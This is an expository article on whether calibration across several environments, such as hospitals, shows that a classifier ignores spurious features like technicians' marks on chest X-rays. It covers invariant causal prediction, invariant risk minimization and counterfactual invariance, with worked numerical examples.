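# Calibration across environments and whether a classifier ignores spurious features

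## Background: classifiers, environments and calibration

A probabilistic classifier is a rule, usually learned from examples, that takes a description of a case and returns the probability that the case belongs to some class. A diagnostic model, for example, gives the probability that a patient is ill. The classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 70% of the patients who get a score of 0.7 turn out to be ill. Weather forecasters were checking their forecasts this way more than a century ago. A newer question is what follows when one classifier is calibrated in several environments at once, such as several hospitals, and in particular whether this shows which parts of the input the classifier uses.

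### One score, two hospitals

A model might read chest X-rays from several hospitals and return the probability of an illness. Some of the images carry marks that technicians added, such as a letter for the left or right side. These marks can correlate with illness even though they aren't part of the patient's lungs, for instance if one hospital marks images from its sickest ward in its own way. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) suggests looking at all patients who get a score of 0.9 from such a model. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may rely on a feature whose link to the illness differs between the two hospitals.

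An example with invented numbers shows how a mark could do this. Suppose cloudy lungs alone make the illness 85% likely in either hospital. In hospital A, technicians mark ill and healthy patients equally often, so a mark leaves the probability at 85%. In hospital B, they mark 77% of ill patients and 23% of healthy ones, regardless of how the lungs look. A mark there multiplies the odds of illness by 77/23, or about 3.3, which raises the probability from 85% to about 95%. If a model is trained on both hospitals together, with equally many images of cloudy lungs plus a mark from each, it does best on average by giving those images a score of 0.9, which is too high for hospital A and too low for hospital B.

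Real networks do pick up such marks. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained one network to identify the hospital, and it did so correctly for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Among other things, it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

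Knowing the hospital was worth a lot, since 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without looking at a single image, and got an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing.)

Still, a gap like 85% against 95% is only grounds for suspicion. In the talk *On calibration and out-of-domain generalization*, Shalit (2022), one of Wald's co-authors, says such a gap "may be a sign of model instability". It could also be due to chance, if there are few patients, or to differences in labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal criterion than the other two sites used.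 Such a difference can change the apparent rate of illness regardless of what the model does.

### Features, labels, environments and ordinary training

The features X are everything the classifier receives, which here means all the pixels, including the marks. The label Y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The classifier f maps X to a score f(X) between 0 and 1. An environment E, which many papers call a "domain", is a setting with its own joint distribution of features and label. Here, each hospital is an environment. The same f is used in every environment and does not receive the environment as a separate input, although the image may contain enough information to identify it.

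The ordinary way to train f is empirical risk minimization (ERM). One pools the training cases from all hospitals, n of them, and picks from the available family of classifiers the one with the smallest average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty for being wrong, for example the squared difference between score and label. The hospital appears nowhere in this formula. If using the marks lowers the average loss on the pooled data, ERM favours using them, whatever they will be worth in the next hospital.

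Zech and colleagues tested this directly. They built training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 at a third system, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, and its AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

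### Calibration, level sets and sharpness

A classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives out,

E[Y | f(X) = p] = p.

Here E with square brackets is an average, and E alone is the environment. The left-hand side is the average label among cases with score p, which is the fraction who are ill because labels are 0 or 1. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920 that compares forecasts with outcomes in the same way. The forecast chance of rain was between 40% and 49% on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them (53%), so those forecasts were somewhat low.

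All the cases that get the same score form a level set, and calibration constrains only the average outcome over each level set. A level set with score 0.5 might hold a hundred patients who each have an even chance of being ill, or fifty who are certainly ill and fifty who are certainly well. Two calibrated forecasters can average over different sets of days, so they can give 60% and 30% for the same day without contradiction, as Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*.

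Calibration makes a classifier's score usable for decisions. Gopalan and Hu show that someone who has only a calibrated score does best by treating it as the true probability. For example, if missing an illness is ten times worse than treating a healthy patient, a doctor can work out the cut-off score for treatment once and keep using it.

A cut-off chosen at one hospital can fail badly at another if the classifier's scores shift. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, chose cut-offs on NIH images and applied them to images from Stanford. For edema (fluid in the lungs), one of their networks caught 42.4% of cases at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC above 0.82. So a model can rank patients mostly correctly even when the scale of its scores is badly off. The experiment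 does not show whether marks caused this.

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated without using its input. Suppose the X-ray model scores 800 patients and, to keep the arithmetic short, uses only two scores. It gives 0.1 to 600 patients, of whom 60 are ill, and 0.9 to 200 patients, of whom 180 are ill, so it is perfectly calibrated on these patients. In total, 240 of the 800 are ill, so a model that ignores the image and always outputs 0.3 is perfectly calibrated too. Its only level set contains all the patients, so a doctor can't use its score to distinguish one patient from another.

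What the constant lacks is sharpness: its predictions do not spread away from the base rate, the overall fraction who are ill. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) defines sharpness as Var(E[Y | f(X)]), the variance of the true illness rate from one level set to another, and gives a decomposition that shows where it counts:

mean squared error = Var(Y) − sharpness + lack of calibration.

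For the 800 patients, Var(Y) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The constant has zero sharpness, so its error is the full 0.21. The two-score model has a sharpness of 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.12, so its error is 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09. The last term is zero for both, so calibration does not distinguish them. The constant ignores the technicians' marks because it ignores every feature.

### Pooled and per hospital

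Real classifiers are never perfectly calibrated, so one needs a measure of how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the N cases into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed frequency of the label, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases n(b):

ECE = Σ over bins b of (n(b)/N) × |frequency(b) − average score(b)|.

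Now suppose that the 800 patients came from two hospitals, 400 from each.

| Score | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 of 300 ill (15%) | 15 of 300 ill (5%) | 60 of 600 ill (10%) |
| 0.9 | 85 of 100 ill (85%) | 95 of 100 ill (95%) | 180 of 200 ill (90%) |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

For the pool, the sum is (600/800) × |0.10 − 0.1| + (200/800) × |0.90 − 0.9| = 0. For hospital A, it is (300/400) × |0.15 − 0.1| + (100/400) × |0.85 − 0.9| = 0.0375 + 0.0125 = 0.05, and for hospital B it is also 0.05. The scores are too extreme in A and not extreme enough in B, so the two hospitals' errors at each score have opposite signs. Pooling adds these errors before taking the absolute value, so they cancel.

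The same thing can happen inside one hospital if the bins are too wide. If all 400 patients of hospital A are put into a single bin, the average score is 0.3, the frequency of illness is 32.5%, and the ECE drops from 0.05 to 0.025, although no prediction has changed. An ECE therefore means little unless the reader knows the bins and the set of cases used to compute it.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines predictions as calibrated on a given set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. The scores of the 800 patients add up to 240, the number who are ill, so they are calibrated on the full set. They are not calibrated on either hospital, because they add up to 120 in each, while 130 patients are ill in A and 110 in B.

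A good calibration result on pooled data is thus compatible with a model that is wrong in every hospital it came from. Wald and colleagues warn that the standard repair, adjusting the scores until they fit the pooled data, can produce just such a model. What they ask for is calibration across environments, meaning that for every hospital e in the training data and every score p that occurs there,

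E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e] = p.

Existing X-ray models can be far from calibrated. Zech and colleagues plotted observed frequency against score for their networks. A calibrated model would give a line of slope 1, but the slopes ranged from 0.047, for a network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4 for the reverse.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) drew separate calibration curves for two makes of scanner at a Spanish hospital, one of which leaves an "R" in the corner of its images. For enlarged hearts, the model's scores were overconfident by about the same amount on both scanners, unlike the failure in the table above, where one score means two different things. For collapsed lungs, the curve for the scanner with the "R" looked the worst, but it was based on four positive cases, so I would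 not read much into it.

### What the hospital adds to the score

The difference between those two faults has a standard name in probability. Y is conditionally independent of E given f(X), in symbols

Y ⫫ E | f(X),

if, once the score is known, learning the hospital does not change the probability of illness. Written out, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, E = e) is the same for every hospital e in which the score p occurs. In the table this fails: a patient with a score of 0.9 has an 85% chance of being ill if the image came from A and 95% if it came from B.

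Hospitals can meet the condition even if they have different proportions of ill patients. Suppose one hospital has 300 patients with a score of 0.9 and 100 with a score of 0.1, another has the reverse, and the scores are exactly right in both. Then 70% of patients are ill in the first and 30% in the second, but the scores account for all of that difference. A classifier that is calibrated in every hospital meets the condition, because the probability of illness at score p is then p in all of them.

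However, the condition relates only the score, the label and the hospital, and does not involve the marks. A model ignores the marks if its score would stay the same when someone changed the mark and left the rest of the image alone.

Even looking inside the model may not settle that. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head, a component that weights different parts of an image, that gave more weight to the corner where text tends to be than to the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. They then switched the head off in a diagnostic model of the same type. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of those 123 images and 5.2% of the others, which is no real difference. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the result fits equally well with a model whose diagnoses never depended much on the text.

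Calibration is a check on a model's outputs, and the question is whether passing it in every hospital shows that the model ignores the marks in its inputs. Wald and colleagues prove that it does for certain linear models, given enough sufficiently different hospitals. Shalit left the question open for models in general, and listed "Is calibration a red herring here?" as his first open question.

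## How spurious features differ from causal ones

A radiologist is right to use a shadow on the lung to detect illness, even though the shadow is an effect of the illness and not a cause. A technician's mark doesn't cause illness either, so that can't be the only problem with using it. Wald and colleagues attribute the problem to the way the mark's relationship to illness changes from one hospital to the next, and they make this precise with a causal graph. In such a graph, an arrow from A to B means that changing A may change the distribution of B.

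### The graph, arrow by arrow

One example is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' health records, including X-rays. In the causal graph, an arrow runs from smoking to cancer because smoking causes cancer, which makes smoking a causal feature. Another arrow runs from the hospital to smoking because some hospitals serve more smokers than others. Smoking still affects patients the same way at every hospital.

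The other features are anti-causal, meaning that the label influences them. Cancer influences the signs of disease in the image, such as infections visible on a chest X-ray. The hospital doesn't influence these signs, since cancer looks the same on an X-ray in any hospital. Both cancer and the hospital influence the marks. Cancer does so, for instance, because technicians mark the sickest patients in a special way, and the hospital does so because each hospital has its own habits.

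Wald and colleagues also assume that there are no hidden variables and that no arrow runs directly from the hospital to cancer. If there were such an arrow, the link between features and cancer in a new hospital could be arbitrarily different from anything in the training data.

With the graph in place, they define spuriousness for a representation Φ(X), which is anything one computes from the features: a single feature, several of them, or the classifier's score. It contains a spurious correlation if the label and the environment remain dependent given Φ(X), in symbols

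Y ⫫̸ E | Φ(X).

In other words, someone who already knows Φ(X) would still learn something about the patient's illness from the name of the hospital.

The marks meet this definition because cancer and the hospital both influence them. A mark is cause for concern if the hospital marks mostly the sickest patients, but not if it marks nearly everyone. So anyone interpreting a mark needs to know which hospital it came from.

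The signs of disease are harder to classify. Wald and colleagues call them non-spurious and state in their main text that illness and hospital are independent given these signs alone. This is true if all hospitals have the same proportion of ill patients, but it generally fails when smoking rates differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers who come for an X-ray have cancer, and that a sign appears in 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of those without. These rates are the same in hospitals A and B, which differ only in that 20% of patients smoke in A and 60% in B.

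| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among all patients | 12% | 26% |
| Cancer among patients with the sign | 52% | 74% |
| Cancer among smokers with the sign | 84% | 84% |
| Cancer among non-smokers with the sign | 30% | 30% |

The sign multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.8/0.1 = 8 in either hospital. But the odds start out higher in B, so they also end up higher. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the same problem for models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. There the writer's sentiment Y produces the words X, and the joint distribution in environment e is

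P⁽ᵉ⁾(X, Y) = P(X | Y) P⁽ᵉ⁾(Y).

Even if P(X | Y) is the same in every environment, the best prediction from a given set of words depends on the share of positive texts.

The difference between the hospitals in the table disappears once we also know who smokes. This agrees with the appendix of Wald and colleagues, which states the condition that does follow from their graph, that illness and hospital are independent given both smoking and the signs. Whether a symptom is stable can therefore depend on which other features the model has.

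### Stable symptoms and unstable causes

Some papers treat "spurious" as the opposite of "causal". *From Training to Deployment* (2026), for example, divides features into causal ones, which directly drive the outcome, and spurious ones, which are all the rest. Under this definition, a sign of cancer on an X-ray is spurious because it does not cause the cancer, even though radiologists look for it.

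*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) covers ways to choose predictors for clinical models that have to work in new settings. One approach, which the review attributes to Piccininni, keeps only the causes of the outcome. This would leave almost no predictors for a model that reads X-rays, since the signs of a disease in an image are effects of the disease. Another approach, from Lemmon and colleagues, keeps the effects too. But in the lung cancer graph, the marks are also an effect of the disease, so this rule would keep them along with the signs. Neither rule separates the signs from the marks, because the difference between them is the arrow from the hospital.

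Statisticians use "spurious" in an older sense, for a correlation between two things when neither causes the other. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, use a formal version of this. Two variables X and Y have a spurious correlation if they are dependent, but some other variable depends on X and not on Y, which rules out that X causes Y, and some other variable depends on Y and not on X, which rules out the reverse. (Each of these comparisons may hold some further variables fixed.)

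A correlation can be spurious in this older sense and still be stable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon determines both how far the tide rises and falls and how bright the night is. Changing the tide would not make the night brighter, but one could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night. In the lung cancer graph, by contrast, the disease influences the marks, so the link is causal, but it differs between hospitals.

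A cause can also look unstable when another cause is missing from the data. Suppose that asbestos also causes lung cancer but isn't in the health records, and that 10% of smokers who never worked with asbestos get cancer, compared with 50% of those who did (invented numbers again). In a hospital where one smoker in ten worked with asbestos, 14% of smokers have cancer. In a hospital near a shipyard, where half of smokers worked with it, 30% do. Smoking does the same harm in both places, but a model that uses only smoking as a feature can't predict the correct cancer rate for smokers in both.

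Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that predictions from all the direct causes of an outcome are stable across environments, but predictions from only some of them may not be. A hidden cause doesn't make predictions unstable if it has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the causes in the data. Asbestos exposure fails the first condition because it is more common near a shipyard.

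A cause can also look unstable if the environment affects the label directly. For example, Mount Sinai uses a looser criterion for pneumonia, so two patients with identical lungs could get different labels at different sites. When that happens, no choice of features will make the predictions stable. As a partial remedy when such interference is rare, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of features if its relation to the label is stable in all but a few environments.

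### Stable across which environments?

If every hospital marked its patients the way hospital B does in the previous section's example, a mark would always multiply the odds of illness by 3.3. It would then be a stable feature, and a model could safely use it. The mark becomes spurious only when the set of environments also includes hospital A, so whether a feature is spurious depends on which environments are considered.

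Calling a correlation spurious requires choosing the distributions across which it should be stable. Bell and Wang note that every correlation breaks down under some conceivable distribution, so requiring stability everywhere would make all correlations spurious. They also complain that researchers rarely specify which distributions they care about. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, cites a similar problem in physics, where physicists took the length of an object to be invariant until relativity introduced a wider class of transformations.

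The dependence on environments is explicit in invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues propose for finding causes. They assume that there is a set S* of features such that, in every environment e,

Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ restricted to S*, εᵉ),

where the noise εᵉ is independent of the features in S*, and both g and the distribution of the noise are the same in all environments. The complete set of direct causes satisfies this if nothing interferes with Y itself. The method then has three steps:

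1. For every subset S of the features, test whether the distribution of Y given the features in S is the same in all environments.
2. Keep all the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Return only the features that appear in every one of them.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, S*, the set of true causes, passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, the features common to all passing sets must lie inside S*, so the method returns no false causes.

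In the lung cancer graph, with plenty of data, "smoking" and "smoking and signs" both pass the invariance test. "Signs" alone fails, for the reason given in the table, and so does any set that includes the marks. Smoking is the only feature in both passing sets, so invariant causal prediction drops the signs, even though using them with smoking would make the model more accurate and keep it stable. This makes sense for finding causes, but it is a poor way to build a diagnostic model.

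With data from only one hospital, the method identifies no causes, because the empty set passes trivially. With unlimited data, adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it can identify. In simulations of 100 different scenarios, Peters and colleagues kept the rate of false selections at or below the intended 5%, while every competing method had a rate of 40% or more in at least one scenario. Because their method is cautious, it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, while a rival called LiNGAM was the best in 54.

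Environments can also be defined by a characteristic of the people in the data. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023) extends the method to other kinds of outcome and applies it to the survival times of seriously ill hospital patients. The patients were grouped into environments by how many other illnesses they had. The full set of predictors was not stable across these groups, but all the sets that passed the test shared two features, age and whether the patient had cancer. Grouping the patients differently could have given a different result.

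### Definitions that don't need environments

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a test that many practitioners already use: change something in the input that shouldn't matter, and see whether the prediction changes. Let Z be a variable that should not influence predictions, and let X(z) be the input that one would have seen if Z had been z, with all else the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that f, the predictor, gives the same output whatever the value of Z:

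f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero. If Z is the presence of a mark, X(z) and X(z′) are the same patient's X-ray with and without it.

This definition concerns individual cases and makes sense within a single hospital, but someone has to choose Z. Veitch and colleagues discuss a model that predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote the review helpful, with the reviewer's sentiment as Z. Sentiment and helpfulness might go together because they share a common cause. Perhaps books get more positive reviews, and people who buy books also vote "helpful" more readily. They might also go together because of how someone selected the reviews for the dataset. But an enthusiastic reviewer may also write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Veitch and colleagues call the decision about whether a model may use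 that link a "problem-specific judgement".

A counterfactually invariant model cannot use a feature that Z influences, even if the feature is perfectly stable and helps in every environment. This conflict between invariance and stability disappears if the association between the input and the label is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious. In that case, once one knows Z and the part of the input that Z does not influence, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

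Ordinary data never contain the same review written in two moods, so nobody can check the definition on them directly. Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that one can check, and these depend on the direction of causation. If the label influences the features, as with disease and X-rays, a counterfactually invariant f must satisfy

f(X) ⫫ Z | Y.

If the label influences the features, a counterfactually invariant classifier must give ill patients with and without a mark the same distribution of scores, and likewise for healthy patients. If instead the features influence the label, and a common cause links the mark (Z) to the label, the distribution of scores across all patients must be the same with and without a mark, written f(X) ⫫ Z. Meeting the right condition does not prove counterfactual invariance, because adding a mark could raise some patients' scores and lower others' while the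 overall distribution stays the same.

The condition f(X) ⫫ Z | Y compares scores among cases with the same label, whereas Wald and colleagues compare labels among cases with the same score. The two conditions are easy to confuse, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, 2025) defines bias as any dependence between a model's prediction and an attribute A given the true label, and A may be the environment. In the earlier example of two hospitals with perfectly calibrated scores, 300 of 400 patients score 0.9 in one hospital and 100 of 400 in the other, and the rest score 0.1. By the definition of Wald and colleagues, the score contains no spurious correlation. But if the model predicts illness for everyone with a score of 0.9, it catches 270 of the 280 ill patients in the first hospital (96%) and 90 of the 120 in the second (75%), so it is biased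 by Mehta's definition.

Much of the machine learning literature uses "spurious" more loosely, for any correlation that the researchers don't want the model to use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spuriousness relative to the task. If a model should tell waterbirds from landbirds, the background of the photo is spurious because the task is to recognize the bird, even though waterbirds do tend to be near water. A model takes a "shortcut" when it bases its decision on such a correlation.

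Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations to see what researchers mean by the term. Only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. In 44% of the papers, a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalize to new data, in 36% if it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% if it was harmful, and in 18% if a human would not use it. A paper could use more than one of these criteria. The metal token in the X-rays of Zech and colleagues is spurious by all four, so the choice among them doesn't much matter in that case.

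Many comments that mention minority groups are abusive, which Bell and Wang describe as a true and stable fact. A filter that relies on this correlation to detect abuse will also block harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. Many researchers would call the correlation spurious because of this harm. But if it is equally strong in every environment, no test of stability, including calibration, will detect it.

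Wald and colleagues' definition is the natural one for studying what calibration can show, because checking it requires only scores, labels and the names of the hospitals. Its weakness is that it applies to the score as a whole, so a failed test does not identify the feature responsible.

### Three senses of "relies on"

Relying on a spurious feature can therefore mean several things. In the statistical sense, Y and E are dependent given f(X), so the same model output corresponds to a different distribution of Y in different environments. In the functional sense, changing the feature while holding everything else fixed changes the output. In the counterfactual sense, the output would have been different if the feature had been different and all the consequences had followed.

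The functional and counterfactual senses agree for a mark in the corner of an X-ray, since nothing else in the image depends on the mark. They can disagree for smoking. A functional test changes "smoker" to "non-smoker" in a patient's record and leaves the X-ray the same. In the counterfactual where the patient had never smoked, the lungs in the X-ray might look different too.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) gives an example in which a classifier depends on a feature but is unaffected by a variable that influences that feature. A variable Z either adds 2 to a number X or leaves it alone, and an outcome depends only on whether X is even, apart from random noise. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if X is even and 0 if it is odd. Raising X by one always changes the output, so the classifier functionally depends on X. But changing Z never changes the output, because adding 2 never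 changes whether a number is even.

*From Training to Deployment* measures how much a classifier depends on a feature by replacing that feature's value with a random value from another environment, leaving the other features alone, and recording how much the output shifts on average. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with real texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a different label from the one that usually goes with it. It checks whether the model still predicts the usual label more often than when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass this screening are then tested with edited texts, because other words that tend to appear alongside the cue could be responsible for the screening result.

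In the table of smokers and non-smokers, a model can rely on a spurious correlation in the statistical sense but not in the functional sense. Suppose a model's only input is whether the sign of cancer is present, and it is trained on equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals. Its best score for patients with the sign is 0.65. But 52% of these patients have cancer in hospital A and 74% in hospital B, so the model relies on a spurious correlation in the statistical sense. Functionally, it does not rely on the marks, because they are not part of its input. The gap between 52% and 74% therefore does not prove that the model uses the marks, and removing them from every image would not close the gap. Conversely, if both hospitals marked patients in the same way, a model could use the marks heavily and its scores could still mean the same thing in both.

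## Why calibration in every environment is a form of invariance

Wald and colleagues call a classifier invariant if it meets the condition Y ⫫ E | f(X) in the training hospitals, so that patients with the same score are equally likely to be ill in each one. Calibration across environments also requires this common probability to equal the score. An invariant classifier may give a score of 0.6 to a group of patients of whom 90% are ill, as long as 90% of the patients with that score are ill in every hospital. Lemma 1 of Wald and colleagues shows that this is the only difference between the two properties, and that changing the scores can remove it.

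### The lemma and its proof

As the Background section noted, if f is calibrated in every environment, the probability of illness at score p is p in all of them, so f is invariant.

For the other direction, suppose an X-ray model gives only two scores, 0.4 and 0.6, and that in both hospitals 10% of the patients with 0.4 and 90% of those with 0.6 are ill. The model is badly calibrated, but replacing 0.4 with 0.1 and 0.6 with 0.9 repairs it in both hospitals at once. In general, let

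g(p) = E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e],

where e is any environment in which the score p occurs. Invariance guarantees that the choice of e makes no difference, so one function g serves all the hospitals. The relabelled classifier g(f(X)) is calibrated in each of them. The patients with a new score q come from one or more of the old level sets, and a fraction q of the patients in each of those sets is ill, so a fraction q of them all is ill.

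Relabelling also never raises the squared error. The classifier gives everyone in a level set the same prediction, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average label, which g assigns. In every environment, the squared error therefore falls by the average of (f(X) − g(f(X)))², which cannot be negative. In the example, each score moves by 0.3, so the error falls by 0.09 in both hospitals, regardless of how many patients get each score.

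No relabelling g of the scores can calibrate the two-score model in the Background section for both hospitals, because g(0.9) would have to equal both 0.85 and 0.95.

Invariance is a weak property in some respects. The function g doesn't have to be increasing, so a model that gave its lowest scores to the sickest patients would be invariant if it made the same mistake in every hospital. The definition also compares hospitals only at scores that occur in both, so a model whose scores in A never occur in B meets it trivially.

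### What carries over to other hospitals

Suppose f is calibrated in A and B, and a new clinic draws 30% of its patients from the population of A and 70% from that of B. Then f is calibrated at the clinic too, because in any mixture of the training environments

E[Y | f(X) = p] = Σₑ P(E = e | f(X) = p) · E[Y | f(X) = p, E = e] = Σₑ P(E = e | f(X) = p) · p = p.

The converse is false, as the pooled table in the Background section showed.

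Mixing hospitals A and B changes the share of patients from each, but not how marks relate to illness within each one. Suppose both mark 77% of ill patients and 23% of healthy ones. A classifier that assigns a 0.95 probability of illness to patients with cloudy lungs and a mark can then be calibrated in A, in B and in every mixture of them. In a third hospital, which marks ill and healthy patients equally often, only 85% of such patients are ill. Every mixture of A and B has the same 77% and 23% marking rates, so the third hospital is not one of these mixtures and the proof does not apply to it.

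### Invariant risk minimization

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) had already reached the same condition in a different way. They consider photos of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Shuffling the photos together, as is common practice, discards the evidence that grass is an unstable sign of a cow.

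Their method, IRM, splits a classifier into a representation Φ, which computes something from the features, and a second function w, which turns Φ(X) into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, IRM minimizes

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to: in every environment e, no other function on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

If the loss is squared error and w can be any function, the best w in environment e assigns to each value h of Φ the average label E[Y | Φ(X) = h, E = e]. A single w can be best in every environment only if, for each h, this average is the same in all of them. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

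If Φ is the score f itself, this is the definition of an invariant classifier. The classifiers w∘Φ that satisfy IRM's constraint are exactly those calibrated across the training environments. If w is best in every environment, then the examples that w∘Φ scores p have an average label of p in each environment, so w∘Φ is calibrated. Conversely, if f is calibrated across environments, we can take Φ = f and let w be the identity, and no other w does better in any environment. Among the classifiers calibrated in every training environment, IRM picks the one with the lowest total loss. A calibrated classifier's squared error is Var(Y) minus its sharpness, so under squared loss IRM picks the one with the greatest total sharpness.

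The equivalence depends on the loss. With absolute error, for example, the best w outputs the more common label, so the constraint only requires the majority label to be the same in all environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate IRM with a regression problem in which a variable X1 causes Y, with a slope of 1, and Y causes X2. The variance of X1 and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction from X1 alone has a slope of 1 in both environments. The best prediction from X1 and X2 together gives X2 a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so ERM on the pooled data would rely heavily on X2. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X1, the true cause, because it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that the average of Y for a given X1 be the same.

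In practice the constraint is very hard to enforce, because every candidate Φ calls for a separate search for the best w in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed IRMv1, in which Φ makes the prediction itself and w is just a number that multiplies it. IRMv1 minimizes

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The penalty is positive if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and with λ = 0 the objective is the same as ERM.

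For squared error, the penalty in environment e is zero when

E[(Φ(X) − Y) · Φ(X) | E = e] = 0.

Calibration requires E[(Φ(X) − Y) · h(Φ(X)) | E = e] = 0 for every function h, and IRMv1 checks only h(Φ) = Φ. A calibrated classifier always passes this check, but a classifier whose predictions are too high at one score and too low at another can also pass.

### Two bits and two hospitals

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows clearly how much this matters, using a problem small enough to solve by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1, equally often. The first feature, X1, differs from Y with probability a, which is the same in every environment. The second, X2, differs from Y with probability b, which is b1 in one environment and b2 in the other. Their errors are independent.

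The X-ray example from the Background section fits this pattern if half the patients in each hospital are ill. X1 is whether the lungs look cloudy, with a = 0.15, and X2 is whether the image has a mark, with b = 0.5 in hospital A and 0.23 in hospital B. These two features distinguish only four kinds of patient, so a classifier's level sets are a grouping of those four. By Lemma 1, a classifier can be calibrated in both hospitals only if each of its groups has the same fraction of ill patients in A and B.

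| Group of patients | Fraction ill | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, marked | (1−a)(1−b) / [(1−a)(1−b) + ab] | 85% | 95% |
| Cloudy, unmarked | (1−a)b / [(1−a)b + a(1−b)] | 85% | 63% |
| Clear, marked | a(1−b) / [a(1−b) + (1−a)b] | 15% | 37% |
| Clear, unmarked | ab / [ab + (1−a)(1−b)] | 15% | 5% |
| All cloudy | 1−a | 85% | 85% |
| All clear | a | 15% | 15% |
| All marked | 1−b | 50% | 77% |
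| All unmarked | b | 50% | 23% |
| X1 and X2 agree | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| X1 and X2 disagree | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |

There are 15 ways to sort four kinds of patient into groups, and eleven leave at least one kind alone in its group. Of these eleven, four separate one kind from the other three, six have a pair and two singles, and one keeps all four apart. For a single kind of patient, the odds of illness are (1−a)/a or its inverse, times (1−b)/b or its inverse. The second factor changes whenever b does, so none of the eleven groupings can stay calibrated across environments with different values of b.

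That leaves the three ways of forming two pairs, and putting everyone in a single group. Grouping by X2, the mark, fails because the fraction of marked patients who are ill is 1−b. Grouping by X1 works, with scores of 0.85 and 0.15.

The third pairing puts patients whose two features agree in one group and the rest in the other, so it groups them by the product X1·X2. In both hospitals, half of each group is ill. A classifier that gave 0.8 to one group and 0.3 to the other would therefore be invariant, even though changing the mark changes its score. But calibration requires a score of 0.5 for both groups, which makes the classifier constant.

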